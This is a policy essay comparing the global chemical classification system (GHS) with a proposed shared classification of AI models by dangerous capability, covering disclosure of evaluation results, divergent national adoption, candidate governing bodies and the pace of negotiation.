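Criminals could use such a sheet to choose a model and the tools to go with it. Chemical labels carry a similar risk, since a poisoner can learn as much from a skull and crossbones as a worker can. Governments accept this because so many people handle chemicals and need the warning. The case for sharing the classification is a little weaker for AI, because a builder who doesn't know a model's category mainly endangers other people. But the builder still needs to know the category to choose the right safeguards.

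Disclosing the category would help an attacker little. OpenAI has announced Astra's Critical rating, and Britain's AI Security Institute publishes results for named models, including their token budgets. Success rates for single steps would be much more useful to an attacker, because a sheet showing which two steps M usually fails would also show which tools to build.

Only regulators and trusted evaluators should receive step-by-step rates, prompts, records of successful attacks and known ways around the safeguards. For biological weapons, even naming a helpful tool could reveal too much, so builders might get only the category and a list of changes to the model that would void it.

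European companies tell the authorities what their hazardous mixtures contain, and the authorities pass the details to poison centers for use in emergencies, according to the National Poisons Information Centre's *Enforcement authorities will check poison centre notifications in 2025*. In AI, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) similarly recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The sheet for M could include such a statement next to the entry for withheld information. A model that nobody outside the company can use needs no sheet for builders, but regulators may still need one. That sheet could cover the model's capabilities, how the company uses it, its safeguards and who oversees it, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Should Frontier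 AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

A confidential version is harder to arrange for builders than for doctors. A chemical company can ask a doctor to promise secrecy, but a popular AI model may have many thousands of builders, and some may be criminals operating under a company name. Developers should assume that anything they send to every builder will become public. They could give vetted builders more detail on request, such as the scanner's exact settings.

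Developers could also use safety as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that evaluators may come under pressure to leave out a near miss because it caused no harm. The chemical rules suggest a remedy, which is to limit what a company can keep secret and make it justify the secrecy. For M, the categories, the number of attempts and the token budget would always be public, as would the fact that something is missing. Outside evaluators would also need the right to publish their findings without the developer's approval. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted this once, when they gave METR confidential information for a joint report on their risks.

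## Adoption by governments and why shared criteria still give different answers

Model M's data sheet would be useful abroad only if other governments interpreted "Category 1" the same way. Chemical regulators have had shared criteria since 2002. Most countries have not put them fully into law, and those that have done so often classify the same chemical differently.

### What a country may leave out

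Under the GHS's building-block approach, a government can choose which hazard classes to apply in each sector. Transport regulators, for example, cover acute poisoning and explosions but have not covered long-term effects such as cancer, because of the kind of exposure they expect in transport. A government may also leave out some categories within a class, but the United Nations restricts that choice.

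A government that adopts a category has to keep its criteria unchanged, including the cut-off values. If Canada ended Category 3 for swallowed poisons at 250 mg/kg while Japan kept the limit of 300, a substance with an LD50 of 257 would be in Category 4 in Canada and Category 3 in Japan. This would repeat the old disagreement between "harmful" and "toxic", but it would be harder to notice because both countries would be using GHS terms.

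The adopted categories must also form an unbroken sequence that starts with Category 1. A government can adopt Categories 1 to 3 for acute toxicity, or 1 to 4, but not 1, 2 and 4. Without Category 3, a substance with an LD50 of 1,000 would need a warning while a stronger poison at 200 would not. Governments can decide separately whether to adopt a few categories that are not steps on a scale of severity, such as harm to babies through breast milk.

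Governments may merge sub-categories, such as 1A (known human carcinogens) and 1B (presumed ones). They should not merge whole categories if doing so renumbers the others. If a country combined Categories 2 and 3 and renumbered Category 4 as 3, the label "Category 3" on an imported drum could mean either the original Category 3 or the original Category 4.

In practice, the freedom to choose has caused few problems. *Classified Chemicals in Accordance with the Globally Harmonized System* (Yazid, Goh and Mokhtar, 2020) observes that countries have adopted nearly the same building blocks. Countries differ more in whether they have adopted the system at all and in how their officials apply the criteria.

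### Adoption since 2002

In 2002 governments agreed to aim for a fully working Globally Harmonized System (GHS) by 2008. Persson, Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and colleagues (2017), in *The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals*, checked the laws of all 193 UN members as of April 2017. They found 50 countries with GHS laws for workplaces, consumers and agriculture, 15 with laws for only some of these, and 128 with none. They left out voluntary standards and transport, which has its own UN rules.

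More than half of the 50 were members of the EU, where a single regulation applies to everyone. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia were among the 15 because they had applied the GHS only to workplaces.

Progress since then has been slow. UNITAR (2025) reported that the system was still not operating in more than 120 countries, most of them developing countries or economies in transition. The two counts may define adoption differently, but they don't suggest that countries are adopting the system quickly. In 2023, governments set a new target for every government to implement the GHS by 2030 in all relevant sectors, "as appropriate for their national circumstances".

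Persson and colleagues found that all but ten of the adopters had a national income above $14,000 per person, adjusted for prices. Of the 19 countries that had ratified at least two of three ILO conventions on workplace and chemical safety, 14 (74%) had adopted the GHS at least partly, compared with 20% of those that had ratified none. These are correlations, and a government with enough trained officials is probably more likely both to ratify conventions and to adopt the GHS. Cost alone is a less convincing explanation, because a 2019 synthesis for the chemical industry's international council, cited in UNITAR's *What is a safety data sheet (SDS)?*, found that the benefits of adoption were probably at least three times the costs.

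Countries that have adopted the GHS often follow different editions, because national laws lag behind the revisions published every two years. According to the United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025), the United States moved from the third edition to the seventh in 2024, when the tenth was already out. Australia had completed the same move in January 2023. In Latin America, UNITAR's *Obstacles and opportunities in GHS implementation and its links to trade* (2022) lists workplace rules based on the fourth edition in Brazil, the fifth in Argentina and Mexico, the sixth in Colombia and the seventh in Chile. Uruguay avoids this lag with a decree that adopts each new edition automatically.

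Governments in that region also gave companies time to adjust, usually between one and five years. Chile's 2021 decree set deadlines of 2022 for industrial substances and 2027 for mixtures in non-industrial products. Argentina first gave companies 180 days, then extended this to one year for substances and two years for mixtures after many companies asked for more time.

### Four lists compared

Some governments publish official classifications for common chemicals so that companies don't each have to classify them. Yazid and colleagues compared the lists of the EU, Japan, Malaysia and New Zealand as of mid-2018. They started with the 229 chemicals on Malaysia's list, which was the shortest, and kept 147 that at least one of the four had classified for cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm.

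| Hazard | Same result on all four lists | Malaysia and EU agree | Malaysia and Japan agree | Malaysia and New Zealand agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 77 of 143 (54%) | 98% | 70% | 70% |
| Genetic mutations | 96 of 146 (66%) | 99% | 75% | 83% |
| Reproductive harm | 53 of 145 (37%) | 99% | 46% | 73% |

The totals are below 147 because Yazid and colleagues left out chemicals on which Malaysia matched none of the others, such as formaldehyde for cancer. Including them lowers the agreement on cancer slightly, to 52%.

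Of the 77 chemicals on which the lists agreed, 58 were ones that nobody had classified as carcinogens, according to a second table in the study, which compares the lists with the classifications of the World Health Organization's cancer agency. All four lists agreed on a cancer category for only the other 19, or about 21% of the 89 chemicals that had a cancer category on at least one list.

Limits in the comparison also make the real level of agreement hard to know. If a chemical was missing from a country's list, Yazid and colleagues counted it as not classified. This exaggerates disagreement when one country had not yet examined the chemical, and it can make two countries appear to agree when neither had examined it. They also treated Categories 1A and 1B as the same, which hides some differences. For four of the 77 chemicals, Japan chose 1A while Malaysia and the EU chose 1B.

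Malaysia's list matches the EU's so closely that its officials probably relied on it, so the study effectively compares three independent opinions. Japan was the only outlier on 52 of the 92 chemicals where the lists did not fully agree about reproductive harm, though the figures don't show how many of these were gaps in its list. The lists have also grown since 2018. Malaysia's now has 662 chemicals and Japan's about 3,300.

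### Why the answers differ

The GHS lets classifiers use any database whose data are reliable and fit the criteria, so two governments can apply the same criteria to different evidence. Yazid and colleagues give the example of a boron compound that the EU classifies as a suspected carcinogen, harmful if swallowed, irritating to skin and seriously damaging to eyes. Japanese officials had no data on it and recorded "classification not possible". Because Japan's list is not binding, one importer could copy the European label while another left the hazards out, and workers in the same factory could handle drums from both.

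Experts can disagree about what the same studies show. Agreement was lowest for reproductive harm, which is also the hazard for which GHS negotiators disagreed about whether one significant study was enough. The two disagreements may well be connected.

Yazid and colleagues suggest that governments agree more on cancer because they all consult the WHO agency. The EU matched the agency on 66 of the 77 agreed chemicals and Japan on 70, but most of these matches are again chemicals that nobody classified. Of the 19 classified on all four lists, the EU chose the agency's grade for only 8 and Japan for 12, so the agency's influence looks weaker than it does in the totals.

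Classifications also differ because some countries use older editions of the GHS. The eleventh edition has a new category for substances that contribute to global warming (García Couto, 2025, *Introduction to the GHS Sub-Committee Work*). A gas that meets its criteria will have that classification only in countries that have adopted the new edition. Differences between editions probably explain little of the disagreement in the four lists, but that could change because the committee is now reviewing its criteria for genetic mutations.

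### Europe's additional hazard classes

The EU has also added hazard classes that the GHS does not have. *Impact of the new hazard classes in the CLP regulation* (Kättström, Beronius and colleagues, 2025) describes four. Two cover endocrine disruptors, which interfere with hormones, with one class for effects on people and one for effects on the environment. The other two cover substances that persist in nature and either build up in living things or spread easily through water.

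European laws on pesticides and other products already had criteria for some of these hazards. But a company that bought such a substance might never learn of the danger, because the labeling law had no class for it. The law now has classes for these hazards, and manufacturers have had to apply them to new substances since May 2025. The drawback is that a drum can now need a hazard statement in France that no GHS rule requires elsewhere.

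A UN working group is considering whether the GHS should follow. HEJSupport (2026), an environmental group that took part in the working group's May meeting, reports that the working group is still looking for gaps in how the GHS covers endocrine disruptors. The EU and the United States are choosing test cases from more than 600 substances to find out whether existing classes, such as reproductive toxicity, are enough. If they find a gap, the working group could propose further work for 2027 and 2028. The EU itself missed a deadline of June 11, 2026 for moving substances it had already identified under other laws onto its binding list, according to Keller and Heckman's *Inclusion of Over a Hundred Endocrine Disruptors and PBT/vPvB Substances*.

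An AI agreement will probably face the same tension, for instance if the EU wants a class for large-scale manipulation and others do not. Forbidding extra classes would hold every country to the slowest member's pace. A better rule would let a government add a class if it marks the class as its own and proposes its criteria at the next revision.

### The stalled global list

One official global list would remove most of these differences. UNITAR raised the idea in 2008, after finding that four existing lists classified toluene, a common solvent, differently. The UN sub-committee began discussing it in 2009. By 2017 most of its experts and industry representatives supported a non-binding list, but according to the record of a 2018 session, "no discussion took place". The program for 2025 and 2026 still includes only "assessing the possible development" of such a list.

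Meanwhile, national lists have become established. The survey that UNITAR summarizes covers ten national and regional lists, seven of them legally binding. Australia's list has 6,375 chemicals and Canada's has 1,375. The EU's inventory has over 340,000 entries, of which more than 4,700 are binding and the rest come from companies. A global list would immediately contradict some binding entries, and the governments responsible for those entries would have to change their laws or ignore the list. This is probably one reason for the delay.

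Yazid and colleagues suggest starting with only the chemicals that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm. That would be a much smaller task, but it would include the hazard on which the four lists agreed least.

Unlike with chemicals, governments have not yet built binding national lists of classified AI models. The number of leading models is also small, perhaps a few dozen a year. A common list would therefore be far easier to start now than after several governments had each written their own into law.

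### How two regulators could disagree about Model M

Suppose Britain and Japan both adopt the rule that a model enters Category 1 if it completes a standard simulated attack at least once in 59 attempts. British officials rely on the results for Model M's basic setup, which never succeeded, and give M no category. Japanese officials also look at the scanner setup, which succeeded four times, and put M in Category 1. Both governments have applied the rule correctly, but to different data.

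They could also judge the same evidence differently. If M succeeded only once, and the record showed that it had found a password file the testers left behind, one reviewer might call the success genuine and the other might not. The answers could also differ if Britain were still using an older edition with a harder simulated network.

Conflicting data are easier to resolve for AI than for chemicals. When two rat studies disagree, either one could be overstating or understating the hazard. An AI test result is only a lower bound on what the model can do, so a genuine success outweighs any failure. The common list should therefore adopt the most severe result that any member has properly documented, which would put M in Category 1 in both countries. A joint panel would need to read the record to settle disputes over whether a success was genuine.

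Each entry could follow M's data sheet and also include the edition of the criteria. That would distinguish untested models from those that fell below the threshold, which was not possible for chemicals in the four-list comparison.

### Who could keep the criteria and the list

The bodies that negotiated the GHS still share its upkeep. AI might need a similar division, because no candidate can do everything.

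Members of the network of government AI institutes already run joint tests, so the network would be the natural body to maintain test conditions and could publish a first list of results. But it still has to extend its guidance to agents, and it cannot require any government to use its results. China is not a member, though the British and American institutes have tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3.

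*A standards body.* The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have a joint committee on AI that includes Chinese experts. In 2023 the two bodies published a standard for how organizations manage AI. ISO usually takes about three years to write a standard, which is long for capability tests. Technical standards for the GHS helped large companies in Latin America prepare for later laws, but UNITAR's experience there suggests two further problems. Readers sometimes had to pay for the standards, and some standards bodies wrote them without involving everyone affected.

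The EU is the only candidate with broad legal powers over the developers of the leading models, including the power to fine them. Other countries might copy a European list of models, as Malaysia seems to have done with chemicals. Ukraine's 2024 chemical regulation also follows the European one, and Switzerland voluntarily keeps its law consistent with the EU's. But the United States and China are unlikely to accept categories that the EU sets alone. The AI Office would also have to publish results that it now receives in confidence.

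The United Nations could offer the widest membership. In 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The panel is meant to assess evidence without prescribing policy, so it could review criteria but not impose them. Funding is also a problem. The Compliance Center's *UN Postpones the 49th Session of the GHS* (2025) reports that the UN moved the GHS session planned for December 2025 to July 2026 because a cash shortage had left it without enough staff.

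A channel between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers and involve only two governments. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The American treasury secretary also described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America did not find it in any written statement from the talks. The two governments have not written down even this general promise, so they are not close to agreeing on token budgets. They could still use the incident channel to tell each other when a model reaches a severe category.

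Much depends on US domestic policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess risks, undergo outside testing and admit evaluators into the company. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a law would have to define "much stronger", and a shared category for AI research could supply the definition.

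In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill already under consideration there. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The lack of licenses matters for harmonization, since chemical regulators accept one another's data partly because laboratories are inspected. Anthropic has promised to rewrite a passage in the draft on overriding state laws.

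The White House is a larger obstacle. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation". Shared criteria without shared safeguards might be easier for his administration to accept, since they would not require it to regulate anything.

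For now the most realistic arrangement is for the institutes to keep the tests and a public list, and for the EU and any willing government to refer to that list in their own laws. This requires no new organization and does not have to wait for Congress.

### Is a decade of negotiation too slow?

The obvious objection is that harmonization would be too slow to keep up with AI. At the pace of the GHS, talks that began today would produce criteria in 2036, and most countries would still not be using them twenty years later.

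Even a short delay can matter in AI. The seven-month postponement of the GHS session probably did little harm to chemical safety. During roughly the same seven months, AI models went from never completing AISI's simulated attack on a company network to completing it in seven out of ten attempts.

The chemical negotiators spent much of the decade on work that a first AI agreement could skip. They covered every major hazard at once, along with labels, data sheets and mixtures, and had to reconcile laws that whole industries already followed. A few governments could begin with cyberattacks and a single category, defined, for example, by one genuine success in 59 attempts at a standard simulated attack, with 100 million tokens per attempt. They would put any model that qualified on a common list and notify one another, but each government would still choose its own safeguards.

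This category would soon be too easy to meet, since at least five models had completed AISI's network by July 2026. Members would need to revise the agreement on fixed dates, perhaps every six months. They could add a more severe category each time but should leave the old one in place, so that earlier classifications keep their meaning.

Governments would also have to decide in advance what happens if they cannot agree on a revision. If the old edition expired, any one government could end the agreement by refusing to sign. A safer rule would keep the old edition in force, even if it is out of date, until governments adopt a new one.

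National laws could still undo the advantage. With a new edition every six months, a country that allowed a five-year transition would end up ten editions behind. Chemical companies need that time partly to rewrite data sheets and use up labeled stock. AI developers have no such stock, but they need time to run tests and build safeguards. A law that adopted each edition automatically, like Uruguay's decree, would keep up better, but legislators would have to trust an outside body with rules they had not read. They might accept this more readily if only the tests and categories updated automatically and legislators still set the safeguards and penalties.

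A small, fast agreement has drawbacks too. The first limit may be poor, and developers may design their tests and policies around it before anyone can correct it. Countries outside the group would have no say, and limited participation is already a problem for the GHS. The United Nations notes the weak participation of developing countries, and eleven full members of the GHS sub-committee, including Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal, took no part in its work in 2023 and 2024. An AI group that began with five or six rich governments would be even less representative.

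Low membership in an AI agreement would do less damage than low adoption of the GHS does. Almost every country makes, imports or mixes chemicals, so a worker in a country without the GHS may handle an unlabeled drum. Only a few countries have companies that train the most capable models. If those governments classified the models before release and published the results, officials and developers elsewhere could use the classifications without their countries joining the agreement.
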